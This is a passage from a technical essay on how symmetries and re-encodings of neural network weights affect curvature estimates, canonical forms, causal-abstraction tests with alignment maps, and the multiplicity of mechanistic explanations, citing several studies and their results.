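If the only re-encoding is swapping the two units, averaging $(3, 4)$ over the two encodings gives $(3.5, 3.5)$, the closest list to $(3, 4)$ with two equal entries. This average preserves the sum, 7, but not which value belongs to which unit. It also loses the difference between the values, since $(2, 5)$ and $(0, 7)$ have the same average. Averaging the product of the two activations recovers that difference, because the product is 12 before and after the swap, and 3 and 4 are the only two numbers with sum 7 and product 12. Together, the two averages determine the activation up to the order of the units, which no average over the swap can determine.

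### Reordering hidden units to estimate curvature

*Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses an average over reorderings of the hidden units to estimate curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights change. Training algorithms can use curvature to choose better steps. Its full description is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too big to compute for a large network. Reordering the hidden units reorders the gradient in the same way, so computing one gradient also gives the gradient of every reordered version of the network. The method multiplies every pair of gradient entries, averages the resulting table over all the reordered versions, and estimates the Hessian from that average.

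If two hidden units have gradients 3 and 4, the table of products has 9 and 16 on its diagonal and 12 in both off-diagonal entries. Averaging over the swap of the two units makes both diagonal entries 12.5 and leaves the off-diagonal entries at 12. If the units use tanh, the group also contains sign flips. Flipping one unit turns 12 into −12, so the off-diagonal entries average to zero, while the diagonal entries stay at 12.5.

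In the example that Artemev and colleagues draw, three hidden units feed four outputs. That makes 12 weights and 144 products.

| Re-encodings averaged over | Numbers left | What they distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering hidden units | 32 | each pairing of outputs, and whether the two weights leave the same unit |
| Reordering hidden units and flipping their signs | 16 | each pairing of outputs, for weights that leave the same unit |
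| Reordering hidden units, and separately the outputs | 4 | same or different unit, same or different output |

The last row applies to networks trained to reproduce their own input, because reordering the inputs and outputs in the same way doesn't change how well they do it.

The 32 numbers in the first row still contain some information about the inside of the network. They might show that the weights from one unit to outputs 1 and 2 usually have gradients of opposite sign, but none of them can show that this is true of the second unit and not the third.

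Averaging over a bigger group leaves fewer numbers to compute and store, but gives a cruder estimate. In one set of training tests, the largest possible group left only 64 numbers to describe the curvature of the whole network. Training with this estimate still clearly beat Adam. Training with a smaller group, which preserved more detail, did about as well as Shampoo, an established algorithm that also estimates curvature.

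Averaging a quantity over an orbit can be useful even when averaging the weights themselves is not. Averaging the weights over reorderings gives all the hidden units in a layer the same weights, so the network no longer computes the original function. Artemev and colleagues tried using the exact Hessian of such an averaged network to predict how the real network's gradient would change. Their group also included sign flips in two of the three hidden layers, which set every averaged weight to zero and left only some of the biases. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes was close to zero and occasionally negative. The estimates from averaged products reached between 0.1 and 0.2 in random directions, where chance would give about 0.007 for a network with 19,850 parameters, and did better along the gradient.

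### Unbounded groups have no uniform distribution

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* remarks that compact groups cover almost all the invariances in machine learning. That is fair for transformations of inputs, such as rotating images, but less so for re-encodings. Reorderings, sign flips and rotations form compact groups, but multiplying a ReLU unit by any positive number or applying any invertible matrix to an attention head's queries does not.

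This prevents averaging because there is no uniform probability distribution over the positive scale factors $c$. Suppose there were one, and let $p$ be the probability that $c$ lies between 1 and 2. Doubling $c$ is one of the re-encodings, so the probability that $c$ lies between 2 and 4 must also be $p$. The same is true for 4 to 8, for 1/2 to 1, and so on for infinitely many intervals. These probabilities must add up to 1, but their sum is infinite if $p$ is positive and zero if $p$ is zero.

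Zhou and colleagues point out that the obvious solution, averaging over a limited range of scales, favours one region of the group whatever the range, and that re-encoding moves this region. The consequences can be serious even in a small example. Under rescaling, the squared gradient score of an attention head follows Kim's formula $a c^2 + b/c^2$. Let head 1 have $a = 1$ and $b = 9$, and let head 2 have $a = 4$ and $b = 4$.

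For a scale factor, a range that is uniform in $\log c$ and centred on $c = 1$ seems natural, because it makes doubling and halving equally likely. Then $c^2$ and $1/c^2$ have the same average, $k$, and the averaged score is $k(a + b)$. If $c$ runs from 1/2 to 2, $k$ is about 1.35. Head 1 scores $10k$ and head 2 scores $8k$, so head 1 ranks first.

Suppose another investigator downloads the same network after someone has rescaled both heads by $c = \sqrt 3$. This investigator's range is centred on $c^2 = 3$, and the averaged score is $k(3a + b/3)$.

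| Score | Head 1 | Head 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average around $c = 1$, divided by $k$ | 10 | 8 | head 1 |
| Average around $c^2 = 3$, divided by $k$ | 6 | 13.3 | head 2 |
| Minimum over all $c$, $2\sqrt{ab}$ | 6 | 8 | head 2 |

The two investigators have networks with identical outputs and use the same method, but they disagree about which head matters more. The averaged score is just $k$ times the score each would have found without averaging, so averaging doesn't change either ranking. Averaging over a wider range makes $k$ grow without limit but leaves the ratios at 10 to 8 and 6 to 13.3. Rescaling both heads by only about 14%, far less than a factor of $\sqrt 3$, is enough to reverse the order. The minimum in the last row doesn't depend on the starting point, because it is a property of the whole orbit.

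Zhou and colleagues describe a cleverer way to average, the Weyl unitary trick. It replaces the positive number $c$ with a complex number of length 1. These numbers form a circle, which is compact, so a uniform distribution exists. As $c$ goes round the circle, $c^2$ and $1/c^2$ both average to zero, and only terms that don't involve $c$ survive. The formula $ac^2 + b/c^2$ has no such term, so both heads score zero. But if we square it first, we get

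$$a^2c^4 + 2ab + \frac{b^2}{c^4},$$

which averages to $2ab$. That is 18 for head 1 and 32 for head 2, the same order as the minimum gives. As with $(3, 4)$, whether the average is informative depends on what goes into it. The trick also has a narrow range of application, because the formula has to make sense for complex numbers. Polynomials do, but a network with ReLU units may not.

Changes of measuring units are another unbounded group, and Zhou and colleagues used them to test these ideas. They fitted a model that predicts the force on an object in a fluid from density, viscosity, speed, area and length. Its typical error was 1.6% of the size of the forces when the test data used the same units as the training data. When the units changed, its predictions were wrong by a factor of about ten trillion. The Weyl trick reduced the error to about 8% in every system of units, although this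 was five times the error of the first model in the original units. A model trained only on combinations of the variables that don't depend on units had an error of 0.5% everywhere, so it is better to use these invariants when they can be worked out in advance.

### Canonical forms and frames

Even a group with a uniform distribution may have too many elements to average over one by one. A layer of 100 hidden units, for example, has about $9.3 \times 10^{157}$ orderings. Unless there is a formula for the average, as there is for the curvature estimates, the only option is to average over a random sample.

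A canonical form avoids averaging. A fixed rule picks one representative from each orbit, and the investigator measures only that. If the re-encodings only reorder single numbers, the rule can be to sort them, so that $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ both become $(3, 4)$. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) introduced a compromise called frame averaging, which averages over a small set of re-encodings, called a frame. The frame depends on the input and changes correspondingly when the input is re-encoded. For example, principal component analysis gives a natural set of axes for some activations but doesn't determine which way each axis points. In two dimensions there are four ways to choose the signs, so the frame contains four re-encodings instead of infinitely many.

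These methods don't need a uniform distribution, so they can also handle unbounded groups. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) develops canonical forms for such groups. For the two attention heads above, one could choose the scale at which $ac^2 = b/c^2$. This gives $c^2 = 3$ for head 1 and $c^2 = 1$ for head 2, where the scores equal the invariant minima, 6 and 8.

A small change in the weights can cause a large change in the canonical form. Suppose two hidden units each have one incoming and one outgoing weight, written as the pairs $(1.00, 5)$ and $(1.01, -5)$, and the rule is to list the unit with the smaller incoming weight first. If training raises the first unit's incoming weight from 1.00 to 1.02, the order reverses. An investigator who compared the two lists entry by entry would see the first outgoing weight change from 5 to −5, even though neither unit's outgoing weight had changed.

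A better rule wouldn't fix this. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that reorderings have no continuous canonical form when each item consists of two or more numbers. For example, two items with two numbers each can be drawn as the ends of a stick lying on a table. If a continuous rule lists one end first, it has to keep listing that end first as the stick turns, because the ends are never in the same place and switching between them would require a jump. After half a turn, the stick lies exactly where it began with its ends exchanged, so the rule now lists the other point first. But the two points are the same as before, so the rule should give the same answer as before, and this contradiction means that no such rule exists. Single numbers don't have this problem because they lie on a line, where two points can't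 change places without meeting.

Rotations also have no continuous canonical form when there are at least as many activations as dimensions. One natural rule is to rotate everything until the first activation points along the positive first axis. If that activation moves slightly, from $(0.01, 0)$ to $(-0.01, 0)$, all the others rotate by 180 degrees.

Small frames don't solve the problem for reorderings. Dym and colleagues show that if all members of a frame count equally, only the full set of orderings always preserves continuity. They instead count the orderings unequally. In the example with two hidden units, we could sort once by incoming weight and once by outgoing weight, and count each ordering in proportion to the gap between the units in the weight used to sort them. The gaps are 0.01 and 10, so the ordering by incoming weight gets only 0.1% of the total. Its share falls to zero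 as the incoming weights cross, so the jump doesn't affect the average. For $n$ distinct items of $d$ numbers each, $n(d-1)$ orderings are enough.

They tested this on handwritten digits, with each digit given as 100 points in random order. A network that took no account of the ordering recognised 25.5% of them. Sorting the points from left to right raised this to 85.6%. With one sample per digit, weighted orderings were less accurate than sorting. They were about as accurate with five samples and more accurate with 25, at 88.4%. With 25 random samples per digit from the full set of orderings, accuracy was only 22.6%. The weighted method works, but *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that it often needs many runs of the network, and usually a new construction and proof for each problem.

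Exact invariance doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, either. Zhou and colleagues also applied a frame to their force model, converting every input to four standard systems of units and averaging the results. The predictions no longer depended on the original units, but the typical error was about twice the size of the forces themselves, so predicting zero every time would have been more accurate. The standard units produced numbers unlike any in the model's training data. When they trained the model on data in varied units, the error fell to about 4%.

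### Robot commands written in two ways

*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (Karim and Chlon, 2026) compares averaging at different points. It studies a model's inputs, not descriptions of its internal features, but the same choices about where to average arise in both.

A world model predicts what will happen if a robot carries out certain commands. Engineers write these commands either as absolute targets, such as the angle each joint should reach, or as changes relative to the robot's current state $s$. The two are related by $a_{\text{rel}} = a_{\text{abs}} - s$, so anyone who knows the state can convert one into the other. Karim and Chlon's model takes four seconds of commands and a numerical summary of a camera image, and predicts the summary of the image at the end of the four seconds.

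Before averaging over two versions of an input, they check that the change between them is lossless. Both versions must predict the outcome equally well, because a model forced to give the same answer for both can do no better than the worse version allows. Being able to reconstruct each version from the other is sufficient for this, but not necessary. A linear reconstruction captured 99.6% of the variation when it had both the commands and the robot's state. With the commands alone it captured 75.7%, which would look like a loss of information.

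Three of the four changes considered failed this test. Adjusting an image's colours was not a true re-encoding, switching cameras failed because one camera was far more informative than the other, and summarising the commands lost information. An invertible change of a network's internal coordinates passes automatically, but averaging over looser kinds of equivalence, such as different networks with similar outputs, may run into the same problems.

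The model was trained on absolute commands for a robot with two arms. Given a future image, it had to pick out the commands that led to it from 32 candidates. It chose correctly 53.1% of the time with absolute commands, but only 15.4% of the time with the same commands in relative form. Guessing would succeed 3.1% of the time. Increasing the number of training examples from 150 to 1,200 made the model much better with absolute commands but didn't bring its predictions for the two forms closer together. Their cosine similarity stayed near 0.37.

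To repair this, Karim and Chlon averaged the training objective. The model saw both versions of each example, and training minimised the mean of its two errors:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\ell\big(g(z, a_{\text{abs}}), y\big) + \ell\big(g(z, a_{\text{rel}}), y\big)\Big),$$

where $z$ is the current image summary, $g$ is the model, $y$ is the true future and $\ell$ measures the error. Success with relative commands rose from 15.4% to 40.1%. With absolute commands it fell from 53.1% to 44.3%, so the repair had a real cost on this task, although another measure of accuracy improved slightly for absolute commands too. The two versions still disagreed on some inputs, with a lowest cosine similarity of 0.78. Adding a penalty for disagreement raised that to 0.995 and brought success to 41.1% for both versions.

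The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and average its outputs. This is safe when the outputs are probabilities and the penalty is the usual one, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Because that function is convex, the penalty for the averaged probability is never higher than the average of the separate penalties. For example, suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for one version and 0.1 for the other. The penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The averaged probability is 0.5, and its penalty is 0.69.

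This guarantee does not hold for directions. Karim and Chlon give an example in which the correct direction is $(1, 0)$ and three equivalent inputs lead to the predictions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.9, 0.44)$ and $(-0.9, -0.44)$. Their cosine similarities with the correct direction are 1, −0.9 and −0.9. The three predictions add up to $(-0.8, 0)$, which becomes $(-1, 0)$ when rescaled to length 1. This combined prediction has a similarity of −1, lower than any of the three. If two predictions are exactly opposite, their sum is zero, which has no direction.

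The example is more extreme than most real cases. The average can score below every prediction only if the predictions point away from the target overall. If their similarities to the target add up to a positive number, rescaling the average to length 1 cannot lower its score, so it does at least as well as the mean of the individual scores. Still, a second model trained to match the averaged predictions did poorly. On average it ranked the true future about 12th out of 384 with absolute commands and 15th with relative ones, compared with 5th and 6th for the model trained on the averaged objective. This may be less because of the geometry of directions than because half of each averaged prediction came from the version of the commands that the original model had never learned to use.

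Averaging the objective worked only partly on PushT, a dataset in which a robot pushes an object across a flat surface. After training on both versions of the commands, the model's predictions from the two versions for two steps ahead had a mean cosine similarity of 0.68, up from 0.18. Karim and Chlon say that averaging alone did not repair this case at all. That is too harsh given the improvement in the mean, but it is fair for the worst case, where the similarity was still −0.35. For some inputs, then, the same commands written in two ways led to predictions that pointed in partly opposite directions. The penalty for disagreement raised the mean to 0.87 and the worst case to 0.14, but it made the model less accurate with absolute commands. The model was already weak on this dataset, the predictor in all these experiments was small, and each figure is a mean over only three training runs.

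The repair was easy with only two versions of each input, but it is much harder with larger groups. In another test, a network classified simulated fluids from the raw coordinates of their particles, and Karim and Chlon trained a second network to match its average over 16 random rotations and reorderings. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 45.6%. When the input was instead a summary of the distances between particles, which rotations and reorderings don't change, the same procedure left accuracy almost unchanged at 89.3%.

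### Scores have averages and words do not

We can average only results that can be added together and divided. Scores can be averaged directly. For a yes-or-no decision, we can count yes as 1 and no as 0, so the average is the share of encodings in which the answer is yes. Similarly, we can average lists of the three most important heads by recording how often each head appears.

We have to translate feature directions from different encodings into one encoding before we can average them. Their signs can also be arbitrary. If one analysis returns $v$ and another returns $-v$, the two vectors describe the same line but average to zero. We can instead average the matrix $vv^\top$, which is the same for both.

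Verbal descriptions have no average. If a unit's description is "fur" in one encoding and "fur or whiskers" in another, no description lies halfway between them. An investigator could count how often each description occurs across the equivalent encodings, but those frequencies are scores, not descriptions, and may carry little information. Suppose that exactly one unit in a layer of 500 responds to fur. Over all reorderings, "neuron 12 responds to fur" is true one time in 500, and the same holds for every other neuron. The investigator can still infer from these frequencies that the layer has one such unit.

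Averaging over rotations removes any information about how a feature lines up with the neurons. A random rotation is equally likely to send the furriness direction anywhere, wherever it started. After the rotation, its cosine similarity with the nearest axis is typically about 0.15 in 500 dimensions. The frequencies are therefore the same whether one neuron tracks fur perfectly or fur is spread over all 500 neurons. For unbounded groups, the frequencies are undefined until someone chooses how to weight the encodings.

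## What happens when every encoding is allowed

Invariants and averages treat all the encodings in an orbit alike. Many investigators instead search for one encoding in which a network's internal states match a proposed explanation, and count finding it as evidence. The claim that some permitted encoding matches is invariant, because an investigator who starts from a different encoding in the orbit searches the same set. But the claim becomes weaker as that set grows, and if every invertible encoding is permitted, almost any explanation matches almost any network. This is the opposite of how Yao and colleagues rate claims, since they consider a claim stronger when it holds under a larger group.

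### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a complicated system carries out a simpler algorithm. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it for causal models in general, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks. An algorithm here is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones. Two algorithms can give the same outputs through different variables, so researchers can't tell from outputs alone which one a network uses. They therefore interfere with the calculation while it runs.

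Suppose a network receives four items and has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes $L$, whether the first two items are equal, and $R$, whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether $L = R$. For the input $(a, a, b, c)$, $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is "false". For the input $(d, e, f, f)$, $L$ is false. If we put that value of $L$ into the first run, $L$ and $R$ are both false and the answer becomes "true".

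An interchange intervention does the same thing to the network. The investigator runs the second input, copies the part of the internal state that supposedly carries $L$, pastes it into the first run and then runs the later layers. If the output changes to "true", the network has behaved as the algorithm would. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

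The investigator also has to decide which part of the state carries $L$, since it might be in a few neurons or spread over many. An alignment map is an invertible function $\phi$ that re-encodes the layer by turning its activations $h$ into a new list $\phi(h)$ of the same length. The investigator reserves some entries of this list for $L$ and some for $R$, and leaves the others unassigned. To make a swap, the investigator applies $\phi$ to the activations from both runs, exchanges the reserved entries, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ before the next layer. If nothing is swapped, $\phi^{-1}$ restores the original activations.

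Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding such a map. The investigator fixes how many entries each variable gets, and then gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ until the swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible. Their maps were rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear.

### Any algorithm matches any network

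Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test is empty. If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. They consider only swaps that use values from actual runs, as investigators do in practice, and they make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of texts and digital images.
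- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own entry, in the right order, with at least one spare entry in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely meets the second assumption, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail for language models because some tokens may never be the most likely output, whatever the hidden state, but this seems to be rare.

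In the proof, $\phi$ is a kind of lookup table. Suppose a network computes whether two bits are equal, and the proposed algorithm stores the first bit as $V$, then compares $V$ with the second bit. One layer has two neurons, and its hidden state is different for each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let $\phi$ send these four states to $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,4)$, so that either entry alone identifies the whole input, and reserve the first entry for $V$.

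Swapping $V$ from the input 10 into a run on the input 00 gives $(3,1)$, a point that no input produces. The algorithm now has $V = 1$ and a second bit of 0, so it predicts the answer "different". We haven't yet decided which hidden state $\phi^{-1}$ assigns to $(3,1)$, so we can choose one from which the network answers "different". There are infinitely many such states, because a small enough change to a state that gives a clear answer doesn't alter the answer. We do the same for the other eleven mixed points, using a new hidden state each time, and then extend $\phi$ to an invertible function on the whole plane. Every swap now gives the predicted output.

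The same method works for an algorithm that stores the second bit, or one that stores whether the bits are equal. For longer algorithms, the proof goes through the network layer by layer and uses the spare entries to carry earlier variables forward. When nothing is swapped, $\phi$ cancels, so it can't correct the network's ordinary outputs. This is the only reason the network itself has to solve the task.

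### A scrambled encoding

The map in this proof is a clear example of an unnatural encoding, because it destroys any readable relation between the numbers and the features. We can't exclude it by requiring that an encoding preserve information, since anyone who has $\phi$ can recover $h$ exactly.

Suppose such a map gives every possible photograph a serial number, in no particular order, and writes a version of that number in each entry. The number determines whether the photograph shows fur, but only someone with the complete list could tell whether it does. Photographs with fur are scattered along the number line, so no threshold separates them from the others, and a slightly larger number may belong to a photograph of a car. Every entry determines everything about the photograph, including whether it shows fur, so the entry reserved for fur isn't special.

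The map also performs the computation that the investigator wants to attribute to the network. In the example with two bits, we calculated the algorithm's answer for $(3,1)$ ourselves, then chose a hidden state that would produce it. The successful swap shows that the later layers can give either answer, but not that the network ever stored the first bit or compared it with anything.

Wentworth wanted to permit fewer encodings because almost no structure stays the same across all smooth encodings. Sutter and colleagues' theorem adds a second reason by showing that almost any structure is present in some encoding if encodings don't have to be smooth.

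### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map by training. To test whether anyone could, Sutter and colleagues used maps of increasing complexity. The simplest left the neurons as they were, the next was a rotation, and the most complex were RevNets, which are neural networks whose calculations can be reversed exactly.

Their first task was the one with four items, each a list of four numbers. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons until it was more than 99% accurate. With rotations, the match to the algorithm that calculates $L$ and $R$ was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With RevNets, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. Whether an investigator would conclude that the network works out the two equalities early and then discards them therefore depends on which maps are allowed.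 In the best of five runs, the most complex maps reached a match of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

One algorithm, which copies the first item in full and does all the comparing later, did not match. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their RevNets were too small for the complicated function that the proof describes. A map trained on only 1,000 examples matched on more than 99% of them, but one trained on 1,280,000 never got above 55%, even on its training examples.

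The second task used Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names, including the answer, come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It answers with the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA.

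With RevNets, this algorithm matched randomly initialised models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with 100% accuracy. The two smallest models never learn the task, even when fully trained, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, although less closely than before training. None of these models meets the theorem's last assumption. A network that can't do the task can still get a perfect score because the score covers runs with a swap, where $\phi^{-1}$ can steer the later layers to the predicted answer.

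These results also show that permitting only continuous maps would not exclude scramblings. That restriction could exclude the map in the proof, which can jump wildly between neighbouring points, but RevNets are continuous and were enough to match an untrained model perfectly.

The complexity of the map needed did change with training. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000:

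| Alignment map | Match during training of the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| RevNet with 8 layers | nearly perfect at every step, including before training |
| RevNet with 4 layers | similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | becomes perfect as training advances |
| Rotation | close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

So the more the model had learned, the simpler the map could be. This is the study's best evidence that a match can be informative if the map is simple. Sutter and colleagues say it inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't justify this formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may supply part of the solution.

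### Whether the maps only memorise

One objection is that these results are just overfitting, since a flexible enough map can memorise which answer should follow each swap. Sutter and colleagues agree that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, but reply that the maps they trained also worked on test inputs kept out of training.

For the language models, this reply is weaker than it sounds, because the new test sentences reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, they found no map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, a RevNet still matched perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well. Requiring a map to work for new names would therefore have exposed the false match with the untrained model.

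The reply is stronger for the task with four items, where each test input consists of new random numbers. A map therefore can't reach 80% on an untrained network by memorising particular inputs. Generalisation may or may not expose a false match, depending on the task and on how different the test inputs are from the training inputs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a more direct check, which is to run the same method on a randomised copy of the network and see whether the result differs. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the large number of comparisons found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. An eight-layer RevNet fails the check because it matches the untrained Pythia model as well as the trained one, so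 its match gives no evidence about the trained model. The result for rotations passes. The paper calls the check a low bar. It can reveal that a method finds explanations where there are none, but it can't show which of several explanations is right when they all fit the trained network.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A network can have a great many such explanations even without any scrambling. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied the original neurons of networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which can be built from simpler gates in several ways, for example as "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)" or as "(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)". An explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and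 which neurons carry their values.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies. For the first, they took two algorithms for XOR and assigned their gates to groups of neurons in every possible way. They found 159 assignments, including some for each algorithm, for which every swap gave the predicted output. This count leaves out assignments already covered by a more inclusive one. For the second, they deleted parts of the network and found 85 circuits, meaning smaller networks inside it that still computed XOR without error. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate consistent with its activations, which they could do in an average of about 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 ways in all. They didn't count explanations that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, so the ambiguity between AND and OR in a single gate doesn't explain why these numbers are so large.

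As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 8 to 3,700 with the first strategy and from 38 to 910,000 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

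These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it in the network. If two neurons carry the same value, both locations may be correct. *Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour, and suggests using more targeted interventions to address it. Two different algorithms also passed every swap, which is more worrying because they give different accounts of what the network calculates between input and output. The networks were tiny and had plenty of spare capacity for their tasks, and nobody can list every possible explanation for a language model. Still, the results show that fixing the encoding doesn't guarantee a single explanation.

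### When two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask an easier question, which is whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To make this precise, let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be the sets of alignment maps that we permit for the interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$, and let $\Pi_i^{-1}(A_i)$ be the set of all implementations of $A_i$ under some permitted map. The distance between the interpretations is

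$$d(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\ \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big),$$

where $d_H$, the Hausdorff distance, is the furthest that any implementation in one set lies from the other set. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is small.

The definition is only as good as the choice of permitted maps. Sun and Toneva prove that if there is no restriction on the maps or on the level of detail, the idea of a shared interpretation collapses into merely giving the same outputs. For any two networks that give the same outputs on a task, three things are true:

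- Both have the same one-step summary, "turn the input into the output", which is a valid abstraction of each.
- A third network could run the two side by side and average their answers, and each of the two would be a valid abstraction of it.
- If both have an internal variable that they don't use, an invertible translation turns the internal states of one into those of the other and respects every intervention.

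The last result relies on another scrambling. There is an invertible function between lists of numbers of any two lengths, so we can pack all the other internal numbers of the first network into the single unused variable of the second. Interleaving digits illustrates this, turning 0.135 and 0.246 into 0.123456. The packed number contains both originals in full, but no simple calculation on it, such as multiplying by a weight, has a meaningful effect on either of them.

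In practice, Sun and Toneva compare networks only through linear maps. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Scores range from 0, when this comparison always distinguishes the networks, to 1, when it can't. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

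Restricting the maps makes the definition informative, but the results then depend on which maps are allowed. If two networks used the same algorithm but their activations were related only nonlinearly, a method that allows only linear maps could wrongly classify their algorithms as different.

### Restricting the maps, weighing complexity or accepting several explanations

Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case which maps to allow. An investigator with good reason to think the relevant features are linear can permit only linear maps. This excludes the scramblings, but it assumes that the network keeps its variables in directions or flat subspaces. The circle of weekdays may still fit this assumption, because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle. But Sutter and colleagues cite work that found nonlinear storage, for instance in recurrent networks, which process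 a sequence one step at a time. If the assumption is wrong, a failed search is hard to interpret. When rotations stopped working in the third layer of the network for four items, the variables might have been gone, or stored in a form that no rotation could isolate.

"Linear" also needs a more precise definition than it usually gets. A rotation keeps the reserved directions at right angles to the rest. Where the architecture allows stretching, as it does for ReLU units, a search over rotations could therefore succeed in one encoding and fail in an equivalent one. Searching over all invertible matrices solves this problem. If the matrix $\phi$ works for the activations $h$, then $\phi A^{-1}$, which is also invertible, works for the re-encoded activations $Ah$.

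Another option is to permit complex maps but report how accuracy rises with complexity, as in the Pythia results. This requires a sensible measure of complexity. The number of layers in a RevNet is convenient, but it depends on the decision to use RevNets, and it isn't obvious that simplicity can be defined without some arbitrary choice. Researchers who use probes to read features from activations have long had the same problem, since a powerful probe can learn to compute a feature itself. They have tried controlling for how much a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how long a description the probe needs. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate was never settled. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity would identify a single explanation anyway, and ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. In their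 experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the explanations to one.

We could also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may be fine if the purpose is to predict or control a network, and they compare it to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but always make the same predictions. Explanations that pass the same swaps, however, have to agree only on those swaps. In the two-bit example, we chose $\phi$ at sixteen points and could define it however we liked elsewhere, so it would be useless for predicting what happens if someone changes $V$ by half a unit.

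Accepting several explanations also works only if the maps are already restricted. Otherwise the list of acceptable explanations would include every algorithm for the task that fits into the network, so two equally large networks would have the same list even if they solved the task in completely different ways.

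## Weighting encodings by how natural they are

Any line between permitted and forbidden encodings is partly arbitrary. An alternative is to permit every encoding and take an average that gives the unnatural ones very little weight. A scrambled encoding that matches some algorithm to an untrained network would then hardly affect the result. But this requires a way to measure how unnatural each encoding is. The closest thing to a worked-out rule comes from the theory of computation. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to weight all possible computers by how natural they are, but proved that the method fails for the full set. The reasons it fails are relevant to neural networks too.

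### The shortest program for a million random bits

In this theory, a computer is any fixed procedure that takes a string of 0s and 1s, called the program, and either returns another string or runs forever. A universal computer can imitate every other computer. For each computer $V$, there is a prefix that makes the universal computer run any program that follows it as $V$ would.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $s$ on a universal computer $U$, written $K_U(s)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ output $s$. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, since there is no much shorter way to specify them than to list them. A related quantity, algorithmic probability, is the chance that $U$ outputs $s$ when coin tosses supply the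 program:

$$P_U(s) = \sum_{x\,:\,U(x)=s} 2^{-|x|},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of program $x$, and no working program is the beginning of another. Strings with short programs are therefore more probable.

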